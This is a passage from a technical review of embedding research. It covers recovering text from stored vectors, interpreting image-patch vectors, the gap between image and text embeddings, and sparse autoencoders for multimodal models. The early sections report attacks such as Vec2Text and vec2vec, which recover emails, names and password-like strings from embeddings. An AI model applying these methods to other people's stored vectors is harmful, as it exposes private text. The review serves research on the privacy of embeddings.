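*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested Vec2Text on newer commercial models, using 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The test allowed at most five revisions and kept one candidate at a time. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

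| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| General instructions, paraphrased | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The rates for GTR-base are far below the 92% that Morris and colleagues reported for the same embedding model. Elaasar and Lopes trained their networks for 2 passes through the data instead of 100, searched less, and tested on unfamiliar kinds of text. Recovery rates depend on the decoder as well as the embedding, so a low rate does not show that the vector has lost the text.

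Vec2Text needs separate training for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) avoids this by using an ordinary language model to propose continuations token by token. The method embeds the partial texts, keeps the 30 closest to the target vector and extends those. It then searches again among paraphrases of the best result, and a correction model combines the candidates into a final text. On 32-token passages, the recovered text scored 50 to 60 out of 100 for word overlap with the original across four embedding models.

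Seputis and Langerak found that adding noise to stored vectors or keeping each number in 8 bits makes Vec2Text less accurate. But *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) reports that a decoder that first removes the noise can still recover some of the text.

### Vectors from an unknown model

Someone may have a database of vectors without knowing which model produced them. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reviews reconstruction methods, all of which need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, avoided both requirements by translating the vectors into the space of a known model.

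The vec2vec method learns from two collections of vectors that represent different texts. It trains a translator alongside a second network that learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones. The translator must produce vectors that this network classifies as real, return each vector close to its starting point when it is translated there and back, and preserve the similarities between pairs of vectors. Removing the pair-similarity requirement cut the share of correct matches from 91% to zero in one test.

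With a million vectors from each model, the candidate closest to the translated vector, out of 8,192, was the correct one in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of text models. In a test with fewer vectors from the unknown model, 81% of matches were correct with 50,000 vectors, but only 1% with 10,000. The method can therefore translate a single vector only after learning from thousands of others produced by the same model.

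Jha and colleagues then applied Zhang and colleagues' reconstruction method to translated embeddings of 50 company emails. For the best pair of models, a language model judged that 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the email. This is a lenient standard. A message saying an expense report was ready for approval became a fragment about an "upcoming expense statement", which gives the subject but omits that the report was ready for approval.

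Translation between images and text is much rougher. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) grouped each model's vectors into 30 clusters, matched the clusters by their similarities to one another, and used the match to rotate one space onto the other. On average, 15.4% of candidates ended up closer to the translated vector than the true match did, where random is 50%. The figure was 0.06% for CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs, while vec2vec was generally close to random. At 15.4%, a picture's own caption would rank about 154,000th among a million, so the translated vector might suggest the picture's broad subject but would not describe it.

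### Naming a patch of an image

Another way to read a vector is to look up its neighbours in a collection that people can read. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that accept pictures. In these models, an image encoder computes a vector for each small patch of the picture, and a connecting network converts these vectors into inputs for the language model.

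LatentLens runs about 3 million image captions through the language model and stores vectors for their words at eight layers. It then finds the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to a patch's vector. Because each stored vector comes from a word in context, the match can be quite specific. For example, a patch showing a building matched "stories" in "building with many stories", where the word clearly means floors.

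GPT-5 classed a patch as interpretable if at least one of the five words fitted the patch, was conceptually related to it, or described something elsewhere in the picture. By this generous standard, 68% of patches were interpretable on average across 15 models. Its judgments agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 examples.

The reference collection can be small. In a test with three models, 58.4% of patches were interpretable with a random 0.1% of the stored vectors, 67.3% with 1%, 72.5% with 10% and 71.6% with all of them. Using 1% cut storage from about 26 gigabytes to 250 megabytes.

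A 1% sample of the stored vectors works for broad readings because a related word is enough. If a word has 20 stored vectors, the chance that the sample includes any of them is only 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰), so many exact words must be missing. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller collection gives less precise descriptions. A small index may distinguish towers from trees but not identify a rare kind of tower.

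EmbedLens, from *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), instead compares each patch with the language model's input vocabulary, which has one vector per token regardless of context. Krojer and colleagues could interpret only 32% of patches with this kind of comparison. Fan and colleagues used EmbedLens to show that about 40% of patch vectors carry no meaning specific to the image. Two groups of these vectors were nearly identical in every picture, and their nearest tokens were "igh" and "jav". Removing both groups left the model's average test score almost unchanged (52.8 compared with 52.7).

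A nearest-neighbour search always returns something, even for a vector with no readable content, and the results can look meaningful when they are not. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues reported that a few stored vectors had become the nearest neighbours of most patches in three models, whatever the picture showed. Such vectors, called hubs, also distort searches of large corpora. Rescaling each coordinate to the same average and spread, separately for image and text vectors, removed the hubs and raised the share of interpretable patches to roughly 50–80% at every layer.

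### Do the words come from the vector or the decoder?

A decoder that has learned to write English can fill gaps with likely words. In one example, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed an email about printing a picture and St. Lucie County. The reconstruction began "Congratulations St Lucie printing", although the original contained no congratulations. A reader without the original could not tell which of these words to trust.

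Embedding the decoded text and comparing the result with the target vector catches only large errors. For OpenAI's model and passages of about 81 tokens, Morris and colleagues' reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target, but only 8% matched the original exactly. A worse text can even score higher. Zhang and colleagues' correction model raised word overlap for GTR-base from 32 to 54 but lowered cosine similarity from 0.94 to 0.87, because it worked from the candidate texts without seeing the target vector.

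Details a decoder could not guess are better evidence of what a vector preserves. The clinical notes in Morris and colleagues' test contained fake names that other researchers had inserted, and Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names in 32-token excerpts. Seputis and Langerak recovered some password-like strings, which ordinary language patterns would not predict. Vectors can preserve exact details, but the decoder's mistakes look just as convincing. In one note, it changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson".

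In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether decoders make up information when describing vectors from inside language models. They taught a model facts about made-up people, then asked a decoder questions about the model's vectors. When the facts matched what a person's name suggested, the better decoding method named the right country 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when they used invented countries.

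They also tried the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the decoder but not to the model that produced the vectors. The vectors could not have contained the facts, but the decoder still gave the invented answer to between 12% and 45% of the questions, depending on the topic. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

An analyst can run a similar test on embeddings by changing one detail in a text. Suppose 80% of the letters in a collection mention a dose of 50 mg, and a decoder always writes "50 mg". It will be right 80% of the time without using the vector. If the analyst changes the dose to 500 mg, embeds the letter again and still gets "50 mg", either the decoder did not use the detail or the embedding lost it. Decoding another document's vector, or no vector, shows how much of the text the decoder would have written anyway.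 Elaasar and Lopes ran neither of these two controls, so their results do not show how much of the decoded text depended on the vectors. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a related check, swapping the vector to see whether the ranking of a fixed list of candidate phrases changes.

Decoded text can also leave things out. Natural language autoencoders train one model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied them to sums such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the target of the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) cautions that a failed reconstruction may reflect the decoder's limits and does not prove the information is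 absent.

### From single readings to a corpus

Decoding every vector in a corpus would mostly produce another corpus to read, and it could be very slow. Zhang and colleagues needed 90 seconds on one graphics chip to reconstruct a short passage. At that rate, a billion passages would take about 2,850 years of chip time. FLiP needs only about 52 million multiplications per vector, so a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could process a billion vectors in under five minutes, plus the time to load the vectors.

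Even with a fast method, averaging the scores across documents loses most of the information. FLiP's scores are linear, so a word's average score across a corpus equals its score for the average embedding. A corpus with equal numbers of documents about sailing and cooking could therefore get the same average scores as a corpus entirely about cooking on boats. To tell them apart, the analyst has to decide which words each document contains before adding up the results.

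The totals then need correcting for the decoder's errors. If a decoder finds a word in a share s of the documents that contain it, and wrongly reports it in a share f of the others, then

true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose FLiP reports "flood" in 1.5% of documents. A check against the original texts shows that it does so for 75% of the documents that mention floods (s) and 0.6% of those that don't (f). The true share is then (1.5 − 0.6)/(75 − 0.6), or about 1.2%. If s were 45% for Tamil documents, and the same share of them mentioned floods, FLiP would report "flood" in only 1.1% of them, so floods would wrongly seem less common in the Tamil part of the corpus. The analyst therefore needs separate error rates for each language, length and type of document, measured on random samples with known contents.

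Rare subjects need extra checking because when a decoder makes a mistake, it tends to produce a more familiar word. If it regularly turns an unusual disease into a common one, a larger corpus will make the disease counts look more precise without correcting them.

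## Do images, text and sound share the same concepts?

In SONAR, a decoder trained on written sentences works almost as well on spoken ones. Pictures and captions are a harder case. CLIP puts both into a shared space, and a search for "dog" finds photographs of dogs, but the direction for "dog" may still differ between pictures and captions. If so, an analyst who counts dogs in a mixed collection with one feature will miss many of the dogs in one modality.

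### Why pictures and captions sit apart

Liang and colleagues described the modality gap in 2022. In CLIP and similar models, image embeddings occupy one narrow cone and text embeddings another, and a flat boundary can separate the two. Researchers usually measure the gap as the difference between the two averages:

g = μ_text − μ_image

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP and SigLIP embeddings of two pictures or two captions are on average more similar than those of a picture and a caption. In a mixed collection, the nearest neighbours of a dog photograph may therefore be photographs of other animals, with captions about dogs ranked much lower.

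Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the "cone effect". Even with random weights, an encoder sends all its inputs into a narrow cone, and the image and text encoders start in different cones. Contrastive training does little to bring the cones together, because it only requires each picture to be closer to its own caption than to other captions. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with another. At a temperature of 0.1, its own caption's softmax probability is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. If the captions moved so that both similarities rose by 0.5, the probability would be e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶), still 88%.

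In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) worked out how training preserves the gap. They assumed the modalities start as two tight clusters that are far apart, and confirmed this for 50 random initialisations of CLIP. Training first flattens each cluster along the gap vector until neither varies in that direction. The pulls and pushes along the vector then cancel, provided each caption attracts about the same total share from all the pictures. Training then aligns the two modalities in every other direction, leaving a constant gap at right angles to the differences between items.

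Another explanation for the gap, from Schrodi and colleagues, is information imbalance, since a short caption mentions only part of what a picture shows. Others attribute it to dimensional collapse, in which each modality's embeddings vary along only a few directions. Chowers and colleagues produced a gap in small simulations that began with equal variation in all directions, so collapse is not necessary. Information imbalance may still matter, because the cone effect explains an offset shared by all captions, while the effect of leaving out a detail such as the sky depends on the picture.

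### Does the gap do any harm?

If the gap vector is exactly at right angles to the differences between captions, moving all the captions along it changes a picture's squared distance to each of them by the same amount, so the ranking of captions and the accuracy stay the same. Earlier studies that moved the averages together found inconsistent effects on accuracy, and real gap vectors are only roughly at right angles to the captions.

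Chowers and colleagues looked at robustness instead, which they define as the chance that a small amount of noise in one modality leaves an item's nearest neighbour unchanged. Suppose two captions lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a picture at (0.2, h), where h is the size of the gap. The picture is closer to the second caption for any h. If noise moves the captions to (−1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), the squared distance to the first caption minus the squared distance to the second becomes 0.8 − 1.2h. This is −0.4 when h = 1, so the picture is now closer to the first caption, which is the wrong one, but it is 0.5 when h = 0.25, so the nearest caption is still the second.

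To close the gap safely, they first remove the part of g that lies along directions in which the captions vary:

g′ = g − VVᵀg

The columns of V are the captions' main directions of variation. Subtracting g′ from every caption embedding moves the captions towards the pictures. In tests with several models on image classification and multiple-choice questions about pictures, this made the results more robust to random noise and left accuracy without noise unchanged. It also helped when the embeddings were rounded to save space, which is useful for anyone who stores a large corpus.

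Rewording the captions was a harder test because it causes changes mostly along the directions in which captions vary, and the proof does not cover that case. Accuracy on reworded answers still improved. The gap therefore seems to be a defect that a simple shift can reduce without retraining the model.

### Sound and text: more than a difference of averages

Shifting the averages does not make two modalities interchangeable. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *COMET*, studied CLAP, a family of models that embed sound and text in one space. They subtracted each modality's average from 19,195 pairs of sound clips and captions, and then looked for directions along which the two halves of a pair vary together. If T holds the centred text embeddings and A the centred audio embeddings, one row per pair, then a singular value decomposition gives

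TᵀA = UΣVᵀ

Each column uⱼ of U is a text direction, and the matching column vⱼ of V is its audio partner. The values in Σ rank these pairs of directions by how strongly they vary together. The similarity between a caption t and a clip a is then approximately

t · a ≈ Σⱼ t̂ⱼ âⱼ (uⱼ · vⱼ)

where t̂ⱼ and âⱼ are the strengths of the caption and the clip along the jth pair. If the strengths are 0.4 and 0.5 and the directions have a cosine of 0.8, the pair adds 0.16 to the similarity. With a cosine of 0.05, it adds only 0.01.

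In a model with 1,024 dimensions, only about the first 100 pairs of directions mattered. For matching clips and captions, all 1,024 pairs contributed 0.1937 on average, including 0.1931 from the first 100. The other 924 directions still held roughly 17% of the squared length of each text vector and 13% of each audio vector, after centring. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the gap into a difference of averages, imperfect alignment between the leading directions, and a long tail that the modalities do not share.

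They tested this division on audio captioning. A text generator learned to write captions from text embeddings and then received audio embeddings instead. On Clotho, a standard set of captioned sounds, shifting the averages gave a score of 30.8 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. Keeping only the first 100 directions, and treating each text direction and its audio partner as the same coordinate, raised the score to 41.8. A generator trained directly on audio embeddings scored 41.1. Keeping only the other 924 directions gave 8.8, not far above the 5.4 for a generator that received no embedding.

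Search results were more mixed. With 100 numbers instead of 1,024, the share of text queries on Clotho that returned the right clip in the top ten rose from 52.2% to 54.1%. On another collection, AudioCaps, the share of clips whose top-ranked caption was correct fell from 40.7% to 36.9%. The tail, or the interactions between directions, may hold detail that helps pick the single best match.

There are only 1,024 of these directions, and some mix several concepts. For example, the captions that scored highest on the leading direction described traffic and birdsong together. Separating the two requires a larger dictionary, such as an SAE's.

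### One concept, two features

An SAE trained on a mixture of image and text embeddings often learns a split dictionary, in which most features respond to one modality only. Feature 12 might activate on photographs of dogs and feature 907 on captions about dogs. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings of COCO pictures and captions from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They gave each feature i a modality score:

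modality score = E_image[zᵢ] / (E_image[zᵢ] + E_text[zᵢ])

E_image[zᵢ] and E_text[zᵢ] are the feature's average strengths on pictures and on captions. A feature that averages 0.09 on pictures and 0.01 on captions scores 0.9. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1. When the researchers weighted features by their average strength, almost all the weight belonged to features that responded to a single modality.

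The most active features were also the most repeatable. Across five runs on SigLIP2 with 4,096 features each, matched features had an average similarity of only 0.16, but the 512 most active, which made up about 99% of the total strength, averaged 0.92. The most active features also changed little when the researchers varied the mixture from five pictures per caption to five captions per picture. So the split is unlikely to come from one unusual run or an unbalanced sample.

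A feature can activate only on pictures without representing "this is a picture". Papadimitriou and colleagues tried using each feature's direction to tell pictures from captions, and many of the directions did little better than chance. They attribute this to the sparsity rule. Suppose an SAE keeps only the two strongest features, and the dog feature scores 0.5 on both a photograph of a dog and its caption. The SAE keeps the dog feature on the photograph if the other features score 0.9 and 0.4 there, but drops it on the caption if they score 0.9 and 0.6. A feature's direction may therefore be neutral between modalities even though the feature activates in only one of them.

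To find features that belong together, they multiply how often two features activate on matching pairs by how similar their directions are:

bridge score(i, j) = E[zᵢ(picture) × zⱼ(caption)] × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions. This score linked one picture feature for surfboards to a cluster of features for related descriptions. A high score does not prove that two features represent the same concept, since surfboards and waves appear together and their features may have similar directions. An analyst could use the scores to propose matches and then check examples from both modalities.

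### What does a shared feature cost?

A two-dimensional example shows why an SAE might split a concept. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0) in pictures and (0.6, 0.8) in captions, so the cosine between them is 0.6. If a picture and a caption each contain "dog" with a strength of 1, an SAE could represent them in several ways.

| Features in the dictionary | Picture | Caption | Squared error for each |
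| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 1 × first | 1 × second | 0 |
| (0.89, 0.45) only | 0.89 × the feature | 0.89 × the feature | 0.2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 × first | 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second | 0 |

With separate features, the reconstruction is perfect but the dictionary is split. The single feature in the second row points halfway between the two directions, and it loses a fifth of each vector's squared length. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, proved that for one concept with a cosine of ρ between its two directions, this loss is

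(1 − ρ)/2 × E[z²]

where z is the concept's strength. For ρ = 0.6 and z = 1, that is 0.2. They also proved that if concepts are rare enough and the dictionary has room for all the directions of both modalities, separate features minimise the reconstruction error, apart from a negligible remainder. A split dictionary is then what good training should produce. If the dictionary is too small, it tends to merge directions that are close together, whether or not they represent the same concept.

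The third row avoids both problems by representing the caption as the picture's direction plus a remainder. The picture and caption now share a feature, and there is no error, but the caption needs two active features instead of one. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) used this construction in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* to prove that any split dictionary of an aligned space can be turned into one in which matching pairs share features, with at most one more active feature per embedding. The resulting dictionary is impractical because the construction also adds a feature for every pair, so a million pairs would need a million extra features.

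The two proofs are compatible because they allow different numbers of active features. Lee and colleagues let only one feature be active at a time. Under that rule, the SAE in the third row would keep the caption's larger component, 0.8 × (0, 1), and drop the shared one, leaving an error of 0.36. A strict limit on active features can therefore cause a split even when a good shared dictionary exists.

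### Training for shared features

Kaushik and colleagues add a penalty that makes it cheaper for a pair to use the same features. If zᵢ and wᵢ are the strengths of feature i in a picture x and its caption y, they minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

A concept with a strength of 1 in both halves of a pair adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the last sum if each half uses a different feature, but only √2 ≈ 1.41 if both use the same one. During training, they also hide the same random features from both halves of each pair, about 20% of the dictionary for CLIP and 10% for CLAP. Both halves must then be represented with the same remaining set of features, which brings some otherwise unused features into use.

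Researchers trained SAEs on CLIP embeddings of web pictures and their captions, and on CLAP embeddings of music and its descriptions. To measure how well the SAE features preserved the alignment of pictures and music with text, they assigned each picture or recording to the class whose name had the most similar features.

| Task | Ordinary SAE | Penalty and hiding | Original embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
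| Pictures, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 65.7% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| Pictures, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 30.3% | 37.3% | 68.6% |
| Music genres (GTZAN) | 37.6% | 67.2% | 71.0% |
| Instruments (NSynth) | 26.5% | 35.4% | 33.9% |

The new features nearly matched or slightly beat the original embeddings on music, but on ImageNet's thousand classes they recovered only a small part of what the ordinary SAE had lost. Features therefore preserve broad categories better than fine ones.

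Shared features also get better labels. Kaushik and colleagues labelled each feature with the word or phrase whose CLIP embedding was closest to it, then looked for the features that mattered most to a classifier for blonde hair. With the ordinary SAE, the top labels included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". With the penalty and hiding, they included "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which suggests that the classifier also relied on gender. This method will give an image feature a poor label if the feature is far from any text direction, even if its concept is clear.

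On COCO, the number of features that activated for both modalities rose from 5,364 to 6,909 out of 8,192. The first figure is surprisingly high, given that Papadimitriou and colleagues found mostly one-modality features in the same model and collection. The two teams used different SAEs and counted shared features differently. Kaushik and colleagues count a feature as shared if it activates on at least one picture and one caption in a test set of 10,000 pairs, while the modality score compares average activation strengths. A feature that activates on 3,000 pictures and one caption would therefore count as shared for Kaushik and colleagues, even though its modality score would be almost purely visual.

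### Equal energy in both modalities

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from a condition that they think shared concepts should meet. If feature k represents a concept that both modalities share, its average squared strength, or energy, should be the same in each:

E_image[zₖ²] = E_text[zₖ²]

This condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared concept. If 40% of photographs show the sky but only 5% of captions mention it, the energies will differ even if "sky" has one direction. A feature that responded to dogs in pictures and cats in captions could pass the test by coincidence. The penalty that Dhimoïla and colleagues actually train with is stricter, because it compares matching pairs:

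loss = reconstruction loss − β × average of (z_picture · z_caption)

The two lists of feature strengths are scaled to length one, so the last term encourages the SAE to activate the same features for a picture and its caption. The weight β is only about 0.0001. The SAE uses matching pursuit, which picks one feature at a time, subtracts its contribution and picks the next to match what remains.

The researchers trained ordinary and aligned SAEs on a million embeddings from each of six models. The alignment ratio in the table compares the contribution of features active in both modalities with that of features active in only one, for matching pictures to captions. A ratio of 1 means equal contributions. The last column shows how much search performance drops when the researchers remove the one-modality features. Each cell gives the ordinary SAE first and the aligned one second.

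| Model | Variation explained | Alignment ratio | Loss of recall after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.859 / 0.837 | 0.33 / 4.23 | 0.224 / 0.125 |
| CLIP-L | 0.793 / 0.787 | 1.57 / 4.09 | 0.039 / 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.754 / 0.742 | 4.07 / 16.02 | 0.037 / 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.755 / 0.747 | 8.74 / 16.58 | 0.001 / 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.788 / 0.784 | 1.37 / 2.18 | 0.023 / 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.884 / 0.885 | 0.71 / 1.48 | 0.007 / −0.006 |

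In the aligned SAEs, the shared features accounted for most of the match between modalities in every model. A few one-modality features had very high energy and mainly indicated which modality an input came from. Removing all the one-modality features made the two modalities' distributions overlap almost completely, while shifting their averages left them clearly separate.

One-modality features predictably account for the gap, since a feature that activates only on captions necessarily separates captions from pictures. The more informative result is that removing them hardly hurt search, except with the smaller CLIP model. The comparison used embeddings rebuilt by the SAEs, however, and these had already lost between 12% and 26% of the variation, so some useful one-modality detail may have been missing.

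The shared features are also useful for editing a query. Adding the caption "is not red but blue" to a picture of a ruby should produce a query that finds sapphires, but the caption's embedding also carries text-only features, which push the result away from the embeddings of real pictures. Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the caption's shared features, and the edited queries looked more like picture embeddings in all six models, with no loss of accuracy on a fashion search test.

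### Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards

Lee and colleagues argue that forcing one feature to serve two directions damages both. They describe a picture x and its caption y as sums of the same concepts along different directions:

x = Σᵢ zᵢφᵢ and y = Σᵢ zᵢψᵢ

To test whether φᵢ and ψᵢ differ, they trained one SAE on pictures and another on captions. For each of 65 human-labeled object categories in COCO, they found the feature in each SAE that best distinguished the category. The average cosine distance between the two features' directions was 0.511 (a cosine similarity of 0.489). In four models, pairs of features that activated together on matching pictures and captions were closer than other pairs, but still far from identical.

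Part of this distance comes from training, because two SAEs trained on the same modality also learn somewhat different features. Lee and colleagues report that image-text distances were larger than the distances between SAEs trained independently on one modality, so random variation does not explain all of it. The selected features may also differ in scope. If the best image feature represents dogs on grass and the best caption feature represents the word "dog", their directions will differ even if the model has a single direction for dogs.

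To fix this, they keep the two SAEs and match their features afterwards. They calculate the correlation between every picture feature and every caption feature across matching picture-caption pairs, then use the Hungarian algorithm to match the features one to one based on these correlations. This renumbers the caption features without changing their directions. The table compares the methods on CLIP embeddings, with the same total number of parameters for each.

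| Method | Squared error, COCO | Right caption first | Right picture first | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One SAE for both | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| One SAE, equal-energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| One SAE, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Two SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

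Matching more than doubled the search scores without increasing the error. The group-sparse penalty was slightly better at classification but had the largest error, as the theory predicts. Lee and colleagues describe this as a comparison of added losses. The original methods also depend on random hiding and matching pursuit, so the comparison does not quite test them at their best.

One-to-one matching gives every active feature a partner, even if it has no counterpart. Dhimoïla and colleagues found picture features for badly cropped images and text features for patterns in names, and matching one of these picture features to one of these text features would be meaningless. An analyst should set a minimum correlation and leave features that fall below it unmatched. Some concepts may also need several features in one modality, as the surfboard example suggests.

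The table of correlations could become too large. For two dictionaries of 131,072 features, it has 17 billion entries and takes up 69 gigabytes, although most entries would be close to zero and need not be stored. The method also needs matching pairs, and many large collections of pictures have few reliable captions.

### Inside models that describe pictures

The same question arises for language models that accept images. Researchers train SAEs on these models' inner layers rather than on a shared space of final embeddings.

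Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined the first 5,000 features of an SAE for the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT-8B. Another model described what activated each feature in pictures and in text, and the researchers called a feature multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough. With a similarity threshold of 0.8, they classed 2,291 features as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. The multimodal count depended heavily on this threshold, falling to 23 at 0.9 and rising to 223 at 0.7.

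A feature can also look inconsistent across modalities because it is untidy in pictures. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, give the example of a park-bench feature that also activates on grass. Their remedy groups a picture's patches into regions, using the patches' positions and the attention between them, which is a measure of how much the model draws on one patch when it processes another. One penalty encourages each region to use few features, and a second discourages a feature from spreading across regions:

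penalty = (1/N) Σⱼ (Σ_g sⱼ(g))²

N is the number of features, and sⱼ(g) is the square root of the number of patches in region g where feature j is active. A feature active on four patches of one region adds 2² = 4 to the outer sum. If the four patches lie in four different regions, it adds (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16.

In layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average overlap between a feature's patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, while the SAE still explained over 99% of the variation. In layer 5, the share of features whose visual and textual descriptions agreed rose by 4.3%. The overlap result is weaker evidence than it looks because the same grouping method produced the regions used for training and scoring. The gain in agreement is small, but because Liao and colleagues applied the penalties only to images, it suggests that some apparent disagreement between modalities comes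 from poorly separated visual features.

### A fault of training or a fact about the space?

Dhimoïla and colleagues think that ordinary training hides shared directions that exist in the embeddings. Lee and colleagues think the split reflects real differences between directions. Each team supports its view with artificial data, and the results conflict. In Dhimoïla and colleagues' tests, an ordinary SAE did badly when the shared concepts had identical directions in both modalities. It matched the true pattern of activity with an accuracy of 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the aligned SAE. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82. Lee and colleagues found that a single ordinary SAE worked well when the directions were identical and had trouble when they were close but different.

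The teams used different kinds of SAE and different artificial data. Dhimoïla and colleagues included concepts that appear in only one modality, while every concept in Lee and colleagues' data appears in both. Running each SAE on the other team's data would show which of these differences matters.

In the two-dimensional dog example, the theory of Lee and colleagues implies that the pair penalty merges the two directions only if its weight exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 0.5. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a weight of about 0.0001. Even if their reconstruction loss is an average over the several hundred numbers in an embedding, which would make the penalty several hundred times stronger relative to that loss, it would still fall well short of 0.5. Their penalty therefore probably steered training towards one of several dictionaries that rebuild the embeddings almost equally well, rather than forcing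 distant directions together. This also supports the view that ordinary training exaggerates the split.

There is also independent evidence that the directions differ. Zhu and colleagues, who did not use an SAE, found that even their leading pairs of text and audio directions were not perfectly aligned. Lee and colleagues offer a proof that any modality gap implies that at least one concept has different directions, but this adds little, because that concept could be "this is a caption". It would be more useful to know whether the difference is the same for every concept.

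If the difference between image and text embeddings is the same for every concept, a few text-only features can account for it and all the other features can be shared, as Dhimoïla and colleagues propose. If the directions for "dog", "boat" and "rain" each shift differently between pictures and captions, every concept needs its own correction, and separate dictionaries for images and text are simpler.

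An experiment could settle this by measuring the directions without an SAE. For each of several thousand concepts, researchers would make pairs of pictures that differ only in that concept, such as the same scene with a dog or a cat, and pairs of captions that differ in the same way. Subtracting one embedding from the other within each pair would estimate the concept's direction in that modality and cancel any constant gap between modalities. Ordinary photographs would be less reliable because pictures of dogs often also contain leashes and grass, which captions seldom mention.

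Each estimate would contain noise, so the researchers should split the examples for each concept into halves and estimate every direction twice. If the noise in the estimates is independent, then

corrected cosine = cos(φ̂, ψ̂) / √(cos(φ̂₁, φ̂₂) × cos(ψ̂₁, ψ̂₂))

where φ̂₁ and φ̂₂ are the two estimates for pictures, ψ̂₁ and ψ̂₂ are those for captions, and cos(φ̂, ψ̂) is the average cosine between a picture estimate and a caption estimate. Suppose that average is 0.49. If the halves agree at 0.9 for pictures and 0.8 for captions, the corrected cosine is 0.58, and the directions really differ. If the halves agree at only 0.5 in both modalities, it is 0.98, and almost all the apparent difference is noise.

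The researchers would then fit one linear map from caption directions to picture directions on half the concepts and test it on the others.

| Corrected cosine | Does one map work for new concepts? | Conclusion | Suitable dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 1 | No map needed | Training causes the split | One, with shared features |
| Well below 1 | Yes | The space differs in a regular way | One, after applying the map |
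| Well below 1 | No | The space treats each concept differently | Two, with matched features |

The answer could vary by concept. Lee and colleagues suggest that contrastive training aligns common concepts more strongly than rare ones, because common concepts contribute more to the similarity of matching pairs. "Dog" might have nearly the same direction in both modalities, while a rare breed might have a different direction in each. The experiment should therefore report results by concept frequency, since an average over common objects could hide a split among the rare ones, which are hardest to find in a large corpus.

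## What changes with more than two modalities?

With only pictures and captions, a concept can appear in either or both. Omni-Embed-Mini, which adds new kinds of input to an existing text model's space, handles text, speech, other sounds, images, video and documents. A concept might appear in any of 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations of these six modalities. Of those, 57 contain at least two modalities, including 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. "Dog" might appear in all six modalities, while a heavy echo might appear in speech, other sounds and video but not in photographs.

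Comparing modalities two at a time can't always show which of them share a concept. Suppose an image feature, a text feature and a sound feature each activate on 200 of 1,000 scenes, and every two of them activate together on 100. All three may activate on the same 100 scenes, which suggests one concept shared by three modalities. Or each pair may activate together on a different 100 scenes, with no scene activating all three, which suggests three concepts that each belong to two modalities. The pairwise counts are the same in both cases, so an analyst needs scenes that exist in all three modalities to tell them apart.

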